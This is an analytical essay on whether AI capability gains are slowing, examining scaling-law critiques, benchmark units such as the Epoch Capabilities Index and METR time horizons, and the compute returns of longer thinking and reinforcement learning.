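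The figure of 10²⁰ has little practical meaning, because a tenfold cut would take a loss of 3 down to 0.3, which is far below any estimate of the floor and so out of reach with any amount of compute. A tenfold cut in excess loss, the part above the floor, requires about 400,000 times the compute on the re-fitted law and about 3 million times on the original. Monte Carlo needs only 100 times the compute for a tenfold cut in error, so scaling still compares badly, though by far less than 10²⁰ suggests. Coveney and Succi also concede that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" and that zero loss may not be desirable. They argue that this difficulty would disappear if models had to do quantitative science, but they offer no measurements of how scientific errors fall as loss falls. Their argument also leaves out reasoning models.

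Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer the objection about the floor, which they call the "pedestal". They start from an exponent of one third, close to Hoffmann's α, and calculate the local exponent of the total loss as the model grows. Even a floor equal to 1% of the starting loss makes up most of the total once the size passes about a million units, and the local exponent then falls towards zero. They conclude that the larger exponent is irrelevant to modern models and that scaling remains unsustainable.

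The calculation is correct, and the table above shows the same effect, but a low local exponent isn't a sign that the method learns slowly. A perfect predictor would have a local exponent of exactly zero. A low value can mean that there is little left to learn from the text, which is a reason to expect small further gains in prediction.

They also argue from theory that the exponent should be about 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent dimensions along which the data vary, so any dataset with *d* above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce 4/*d* as a lower bound, so the exponent could still be above 0.1. The paper contains no new measurements of language models.

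Whether scaling is sustainable also depends on how fast the inputs grow. Coveney and Succi calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, a twofold improvement takes ten years if data or chip power doubles every year. With the re-fitted exponent and compute that grows fourfold a year, halving the excess loss takes just under three years. The conclusion that scaling is unsustainable therefore requires premise 3 as well as the exponents.

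Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, instead draws an S-shaped curve of test accuracy against training compute, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy on the curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching 95% takes 5.6 times as much compute. Shukla uses 90% as a proxy for human-level general intelligence and concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to it.

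This is the weakest of the three arguments. The flattening may be real, but Shukla's fit is hardly evidence of it. He anchors the curve on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and cites no source for the compute of either. He uses α = 0.34 from the 2022 law as the exponent for compute, but it is the exponent for parameters. The compute exponent is between 0.15 and 0.2, which is outside his uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. He also gives the curve a ceiling near 95%, so it has to flatten however well the models perform.

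### Shrinking returns and cheap models

If returns shrink, the leaders' extra spending should also buy them less and less of an advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, build a model of this using the 2022 law in the form

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Two developers each start with a $1,000 training budget, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer spends the same amount on every training run, while the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both get the same gains from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold.

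On these numbers, the leader pulls ahead at first, and the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By year ten the gap has shrunk to about 0.09, although the leader now spends over 300,000 times as much. It shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor and the leader has less distance left to cover.

Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether we measure the difference in loss or the ratio of the excess losses. The difference shrinks, but the ratio grows every year, and by year ten the meek model's excess loss is seven times the leader's. Gundlach and colleagues defend using the difference partly by asking how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. That amount rises as the gap closes, but their formula gives only about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 30 in year ten. A real reader would need more, but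 the 30-token figure suggests the models can still be told apart.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from actual models. Among models that customers can rent, those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved very close to the best available on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

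Gundlach and colleagues also assume that the meek developer gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. A leader that kept its methods secret would hold its advantage longer. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text does not contain. They add that a very small difference in loss might still decide who wins in competitive settings.

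## What counts as an equal step in capability

In the model by Gundlach and colleagues, the leader's advantage shrinks if we measure it as the difference between the two losses and grows if we measure it as their ratio. Premise 1 has the same weakness, because the choice of unit determines whether any series of improving models appears to slow down, advance steadily or speed up. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, so progress seems to accelerate. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so progress seems to slow. Neither change affects the order of the models or their abilities.

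A claim about "linear gains" needs a unit that represents the same amount everywhere on its scale. Degrees Celsius do this for temperature, since a rise of 10 degrees is the same amount of warming from 0 as from 50. AI capability is usually measured by benchmark accuracy, pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon, and an equal step means something quite different on each.

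### Accuracy and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. A gain of 5 points means five more correct answers per hundred, so the size of a gain depends on which questions the designers chose. If most are of middling difficulty, a steadily improving model's score will rise quickly in the middle of the range and slowly at both ends. Near 100%, where scores on every test flatten, it helps to measure the error rate instead. A model that goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5% gains 5 points and then only 2.5, but halves its error rate both times.

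Loss is a better scale for comparing steps. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats per token lower can compress text by a further 0.14 bits per token, whether the loss fell from 3.0 to 2.9 or from 2.0 to 1.9. These steps are equal in compression, but most people want something else from a language model. The recent faster fall in OpenAI's losses is therefore a real speed-up only in compression.

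The same fall of 0.1 nats can also look trivial or enormous, depending on the length of the text. It multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 100-token text becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable. For 200 tokens, the factor is about 485 million.

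The factor of 22,000 is hard to interpret as a gain in usefulness. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the probability of any particular 100-token text is about 1 in 10⁸⁷, and multiplying that by 22,000 still gives practically zero. A good answer can also be worded in a huge number of ways, and its usefulness to a user depends on the total probability of all of them. The calculation shows that a small fall in loss need not mean a small change in behaviour, but it doesn't measure how large the change is.

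### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can measure both the weak models of 2023 and the strong ones of 2026, because the former score near zero on hard tests and the latter near 100% on easy ones. The ECI joins many benchmarks together with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Epoch AI sets out the formula for a mathematics index that it built in the same way:

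*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

- *P* is the model's predicted score.
- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the difficulty of the question or benchmark.
- *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above that scores 73%, two units 88%, and three units 95%. The fitting program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predictions match the actual scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than one at 150.

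On this scale progress has been close to linear, with one change of pace. In Epoch AI's data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and o1 scored 143 in December 2024. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reached 162, the highest score in data that run into August of that year. (Scores shift when Epoch AI refits the index, which is probably why o3 appears there at 147 and not at the 149 that Lorica gave.)

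A given gain on the ECI always multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, because those odds are e^(*a*(*C* − *D*)). With *a* equal to 1, a one-unit gain in *C* multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises a score from 50% to 73% or from 88% to 95%.

But it is only a convention to treat equal multiples of the odds as equal steps. Let *S* = e^*C* and *T* = e^*D*, and the formula becomes

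*P* = *S*^*a* / (*S*^*a* + *T*^*a*)

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. But if *C* rises in a straight line, *S* grows exponentially. The straight line on Epoch AI's chart is therefore not evidence that capability "really" grows linearly.

The bend in 2024 is better evidence. Changing the unit stretches the vertical axis by different amounts at different heights, but the trends just before and just after the bend are at nearly the same height, so any smooth change of unit stretches both about equally. Replotting the data in another unit may curve the lines on either side, but it keeps the ratio of the two slopes at the bend about the same, so it can't remove the speed-up.

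The measure itself could still have changed at that point, because many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. If newer tests also separate models more sharply, some of the bend may come from the tests. Epoch AI warns that the metrics on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress may since have sped up again, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

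### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a unit that is easier to picture. METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents (models that can act on a computer over many steps). The time people took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

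METR fits nearly the same curve as Epoch AI, but with the logarithm of the human time *t* as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon *h* as the capability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*)

The ECI chart shows steady progress and the time-horizon chart shows explosive growth largely because the ECI corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the horizon, which people usually quote in hours. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon goes with about 6 more percentage points of tasks completed, so a linear trend in accuracy appears as an exponential trend in hours.

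METR's 2025 data showed time horizons doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. By November 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to growing tenfold a year.

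METR published an update to these measurements that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, so they were nearly too short to measure an agent with a horizon of 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in March that the set contained few very long tasks and that the human times for many of these were guessed rather than measured. The models could also complete nearly all the tasks, and with so few failures left, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

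METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some results from the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can extend the scale, but they can't give a model a single horizon for all kinds of work.

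The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler notes that the public data can't rule out one such error. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times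 for those tasks too short and the true growth in horizons faster than the measured growth.

### How small gains in accuracy become long tasks

Time horizons also give defenders of scaling an argument that shrinking gains on short tests are misleading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a task made of many steps, where one mistake ruins the whole. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *n* gives the number of steps *H* that the model completes half the time:

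*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

At an accuracy of 99% per step, *H* is 69. At 99.9% it is 693. For small error rates *H* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the errors tenfold makes the task ten times longer. Four invented models illustrate the effect:

| Model | Accuracy per step | Tenfold cuts in error | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 7 |
| B | 99% | 2 | 69 |
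| C | 99.9% | 3 | 693 |
| D | 99.99% | 4 | 6,931 |

Progress from A to D slows in the second column, is steady in the third and accelerates in the fourth. Sinha and colleagues make the same point by working back from *H* to accuracy. For *H* to double with each new model, starting from one step, single-step accuracy only has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. On a test of single steps, the method would appear to be nearing its limit.

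They then tested whether real models behave this way, on a task designed to require no planning or knowledge. Each model received a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

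All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, got the total right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

Another experiment gave the models many words at once and measured how many each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If accuracy was constant across steps, those results imply about 99.99% per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude. That difference of 0.04 percentage points, too small to detect on an ordinary test, let GPT-5 complete a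 task five times as long.

The experiments are good evidence that step accuracy and task length can diverge, but weaker evidence about useful work, since a few lines of ordinary code could do the additions perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their formula also ignores self-correction. A programmer who fixes a bug has not failed, and an agent that fixes its own mistakes can complete much longer tasks than its error rate would suggest.

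### Whether agents have a half-life

In 2025 Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. The chance of failure per unit of time is called the hazard, and when it is constant, success decays as a radioactive element does:

*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is then the agent's half-life, and it determines how the agent does at every other level of reliability. Take an agent with a half-life of one 40-hour working week:

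| Required success rate | Longest task | Share of the half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 100% |
| 80% | 13 hours | 32% |
| 90% | 6 hours | 15% |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 0.14% |

If the model is right, a headline time horizon of a week greatly overstates the length of task a customer can safely delegate. Forecasting would also be easier, because horizons at all levels of reliability would grow at the same rate, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon did.

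The evidence doesn't fit a constant hazard very well. If Qwen3-32B's near-perfect first turn meant 99% accuracy, a constant hazard would have carried it to turn 69, but it didn't reach turn 15. Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models with over 200 billion parameters still had this problem, although they handled long records without errors well. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have it. A rising hazard may therefore be a fault of older models rather than of language models in general.

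METR's tasks suggest a different departure from a constant hazard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. The two newest Claude models in Cotra's comparison also fit a constant hazard badly. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose about 2.5-fold, but its estimate of the 80% horizon rose only about 1.4-fold. A constant hazard would multiply both by the same number, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could account for some of the difference.

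Ord's model has a partial defence, because METR's tasks are a mixture of types. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the first figure with a single constant hazard would give 4% for the ten-hour tasks. The hazard would seem to fall with task length even though it was constant within each type. The half-life is probably still a useful rule of thumb for how quickly reliability falls on one kind of work. The bottom rows of the table are much less trustworthy, since they extrapolate a long way from a curve that doesn't fit well even in the middle.

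### What critics can say about convex units

The easiest objection is that anyone can pick a unit to flatter the result. AI progress looks explosive in hours of human work and sluggish in percentage points. A defender of hours can answer that they have a natural meaning and a true zero, and Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people by the hour. But if each extra hour is an equal step in capability, the seven hours gained between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were a bigger advance than the five hours gained in the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept. On a scale of doublings, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which seems much closer to the difference between two versions of a product.

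Task difficulty may also not rise in proportion to task length. Fithian concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even doublings of the horizon are not equal steps, at least at the short end. The exponential trend could also come partly from how long people take on harder tasks. Psychologists who model response times on test questions commonly assume that time rises exponentially with difficulty. A child who answers a multiplication question in seconds might need years to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. If this assumption holds, steady gains in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do will appear as exponential gains in human time, and the shape of METR's curve will reflect a fact about people at least as much as one about AI.

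Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the hours on the chart correspond to hours of real work. He uses figures OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because Naam extrapolated the METR-style estimates from ECI scores rather than using METR measurements.

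An 80% horizon on real work is also very sensitive to hopeless requests. Suppose 15% of the tasks staff hand over are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. The agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which under Ord's model makes its 80% horizon nearly four times shorter. If 19% are hopeless, the horizon becomes 18 times shorter, and at 20% it falls to zero. A large part of Naam's gap could therefore come from the mix of tasks. The criticism still stands for practical purposes, because a company that wants to hand over real work has to deal with that mix.

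The last objection matters most for premise 1, and the formula for *H* makes it easy to check. A convex unit changes how the gains look but not how much compute they take. If the error rate per step falls as a power of compute, the number of steps rises as the same power, because one is nearly the inverse of the other, so compounding over many steps doesn't improve on the small exponent. If errors fell exactly in line with excess loss on the re-fitted 2022 law, doubling the task length would take 49 times the compute, or just under three years of growth at the recent rate.

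Measured horizons have doubled every 3.6 to 7 months instead. The errors that end long tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than pretraining loss, so most of the improvement must have come from other things, such as reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better algorithms. Sinha and colleagues are right that a test of single steps can hide this progress. They did not measure what the progress cost, and claim only that further investment "might be worth the cost" if the length of a task is a good guide to its economic value.

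A developer needs the same compute to go from week-long tasks to month-long ones whether its chart shows the change as 127 more hours or as two doublings. Critics can therefore avoid the dispute over units by discussing particular tasks and the compute each one took. But they then cannot call the gains "linear", because calling tasks evenly spaced requires choosing a unit.

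## Returns to longer thinking and to reinforcement learning

Longer thinking, and the reinforcement learning that makes it useful, probably account for much of the growth in time horizons. They permanently weaken the critics' argument only if their returns on compute are better than pretraining's or are improving.

### How a model uses extra compute

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes. If it has to answer a hard problem at once, it can use only a few tokens' worth of calculation. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, lets it use more. The model can also build on the steps it has already written, or return to them to correct a mistake.

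A developer can also run the model many times on one problem and choose an answer by vote or with a checker, such as software tests. In a team of agents, one copy of the model might divide up a job while other copies do the parts and review each other's work. The compute used is then the total for everything the copies write.

Longer thinking doesn't automatically help, because a model without the right training tends to wander or repeat itself. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, so habits that lead to them, such as checking a result or trying a second method, become more common and chains of thought get longer. In an early reasoning model that Ord examined, this training raised the score somewhat at a fixed length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

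### Repeated sampling as a baseline

*Large Language Monkeys*, the 2024 study of brute force, covered five benchmarks: real software faults, formal proofs, programming contests and two sets of mathematics problems. Its near-straight stretch from about 20% to 80% solved is easy to derive. If one attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

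*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred, and almost 100% after a thousand. Plotted against the number of attempts on a log scale, this is an S-shaped curve. It starts flat because even ten times a tiny chance is small, and it ends flat because there is hardly anything left to gain.

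For one problem the steep part is short, since going from 20% to 80% takes only about seven times as many attempts. But a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a third of them have a *p* of 10%, a third 1% and a third 0.1%:

| Attempts per problem | Share solved | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | – |
| 10 | 25% | 21 points |
| 100 | 58% | 32 points |
| 1,000 | 88% | 30 points |
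| 10,000 | 100% | 12 points |

The mixture of difficulties stretches the S-curve and makes its middle nearly straight. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% now takes about 75 times as many attempts. Ord finds that reasoning models often need about 100 times the inference compute for the same gain, so a wide spread of difficulty and a reliable checker are enough to produce a similar slope without any reasoning.

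A fairer test gives both methods the same number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them found the answer. On average, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks, by 19 percentage points on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on the research mathematics of FrontierMath. The advantage tended to be smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath the three newest of the six models did better with one long run. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, but the result is the kind of evidence that Ord found missing from the o1 charts. It suggests that one long run can beat many short ones that use the same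 number of tokens in total, even when a perfect checker picks out any correct answer among the short runs.

### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known demonstration of heavy inference compute came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% in its lower-compute configuration and about 88% with 172 times the compute, a gain of between 5 and 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. According to Ord, the higher-compute version made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer.

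In his Forethought essay, Ord put o3's cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. He expected better algorithms to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year and cheaper hardware to cut the price of compute by a factor of 1.4, which together would lower the cost about fourfold a year. At that rate, the thousandfold gap would close in five years. His best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human cost in less than six years, and he described o3's result as a glimpse of what the same money would buy in 2030.

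The price fell much faster. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the tests, verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle. Its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, put the o3 run at about $4,500 a puzzle and the improvement at roughly 390-fold in a year. (ARC Prize had recalculated o3's costs from a later price list, which may explain the difference from Ord's $3,000.) Within that year, the cost of beating o3's score dropped from about a thousand times a person's to about four times. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) shows a similar fall at a lower score, from $200 a puzzle for the o3 preview at 75% to $0.49 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the model had scored 97.5%, level with the two people.

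Ord was right that o3's result did not represent a few months of progress at constant cost, but the price then fell much faster than he forecast, at least on this test. Part of the saving was probably easy, because the original method of making a thousand 50-page attempts per puzzle was wasteful. Developers also had a year to prepare for a famous benchmark. OpenAI had already trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that had helped. The cost of solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle may have fallen less.

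### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Ord tried to estimate how much capability reinforcement learning had added. Developers publish little about this, so he began with OpenAI's two o1 charts. He judged that the unnumbered horizontal axis of each chart covers almost exactly a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, longer thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so training needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. A developer would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

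He checked his rule against a chart from the launch of o3. The chart showed AIME scores during o1's training and then during o3's, which extended training compute by another factor of ten. As compute increased 10,000-fold, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, close to what his rule implies.

He then separated the effect of training from that of longer answers by comparing successive models at several answer lengths. The gap between two models' scores at the same length is the gain from training, and the rise in one model's score as its answers lengthen is the gain from thinking longer. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times the reinforcement learning. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord concluded that ten times the reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three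 times the inference.

He extended the comparison to pretraining using earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute, about one GPT generation, gives the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude again, from three to six, means that reinforcement learning would have to be scaled up a million times to match that gain.

On this account, reinforcement learning seemed cheap only because it started so small. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought the other companies might be able to make one more cheap tenfold increase, after which longer thinking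 would be the main remaining way to turn compute into capability.

### Weaknesses in the estimate

The data are limited, since the two training curves come from one company and one mathematics exam. Ord had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and noted only that another tenfold increase would fit, so that comparison can't confirm the rule. Successive models may also differ in their pretraining, data and training methods, and the token comparison attributes the effects of any such differences to reinforcement learning. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, a literature review by Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), reports that published studies disagree even about the shape of the curve, and that some suggest the quality of the training data matters more than the quantity.

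The million-fold figure is especially uncertain because it comes from multiplying one rough exchange rate by another. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score on hard science questions that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,000. He calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, although the two token counts differ only 14-fold. With these ratios, Ord's calculation gives about 400,000 and 40,000 times the reinforcement learning, respectively, instead of a million. Both are still very large increases, but a small change in one input can change the estimate by a factor of 25.

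Ord's exchange rate also does not account for the fact that a developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model is used. Suppose a developer spends *R* on reinforcement learning and *D* on running the model for customers. Ten times as much training costs an extra 9*R*, and if customers then need a third of the tokens for the same results, it saves two thirds of *D*. The extra training pays for itself if *D* is more than 13.5 times *R*. That was easy to achieve when *R* was 1% of the pretraining cost, but it is much harder once *R* equals that cost. Ord makes the same point without the arithmetic, and it supports his view that the cheap phase was ending.

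A deeper problem is that a fixed exchange rate between training and thinking assumes that the older and newer models' scores form parallel lines when plotted against the logarithm of thinking tokens. If training only means that a model needs a third as many tokens, the older model can always catch up by thinking three times as long. But reinforcement learning also taught models to use long chains of thought. If the older model stops improving after a million tokens and the newer one doesn't, more thinking can't close the gap, and "threefold" understates the benefit of the training. Measurements are needed to establish whether this happens.

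### Whether newer models gain more from thinking longer

It also matters for inference compute whether the line shifts sideways or gets steeper. If the 390-fold saving on ARC-AGI was only a sideways shift, each further gain still takes the same multiple of compute as before, so the saving only postpones the consequences of premise 1. A steeper slope would weaken the premise, because a model with twice the slope needs only the square root of the old multiple. A gain that used to take 100 times the compute would then take ten times.

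McFadyen and colleagues measured these slopes for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, allowing up to 100 million tokens per run. The slope is a model's average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget at which it first passes 5% to the one at which its curve flattens. The last column below shows how closely slope followed release date, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one and 0 would mean no relationship.

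| Benchmark | Subject | Models | Slope against release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | Hacking exercises | 10 | +0.94 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 6 | +0.60 |
| FrontierMath | Research mathematics | 6 | +0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 6 | +0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 6 | +0.07 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 6 | −0.07 |

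The result for hacking is very strong. With six models, a value of 0.60 means that 12 of the 15 pairs were in the expected order, and a random ordering would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The last two rows show no trend. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped any model, and raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. It also states that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute, which fits the first three rows but not the others.

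Some of the steepening could come from the same curve shifting sideways. In the brute-force table above, going from one attempt to ten gains 21 points. A model that needed a tenth as many attempts to reach the same score would start ten times further along that curve. Going from one attempt to ten would then gain it 32 points, so its line would look steeper.

AISI's time horizons for hacking tasks are less affected by this problem, because a horizon has no ceiling at 100%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to 14. Among models from the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If each new model had only shifted a straight line sideways, without changing its slope, the trend would be the same at both budgets. So newer models probably get more from each multiplication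 of compute, at least in hacking.

Ruiloba Portilla pooled published scores by half-year of release and found no consistent trend in how steeply scores rose with longer thinking, though newer models scored higher at a given thinking length and generally kept improving up to larger budgets. This is a looser test than AISI's because it pools different models. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

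Two papers from September 2026 suggest that a better model does not necessarily gain more from extra compute. In one, *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. They fitted a curve in which each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by the score still to be gained) by a fixed factor. The factor varied with the model and the kind of task. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then diverged. The skills associated with a high final score also differed from those associated with continued improvement. Average scores kept rising, from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%. The observations span only a five- or sixfold range of compute, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a further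 hundredfold increase.

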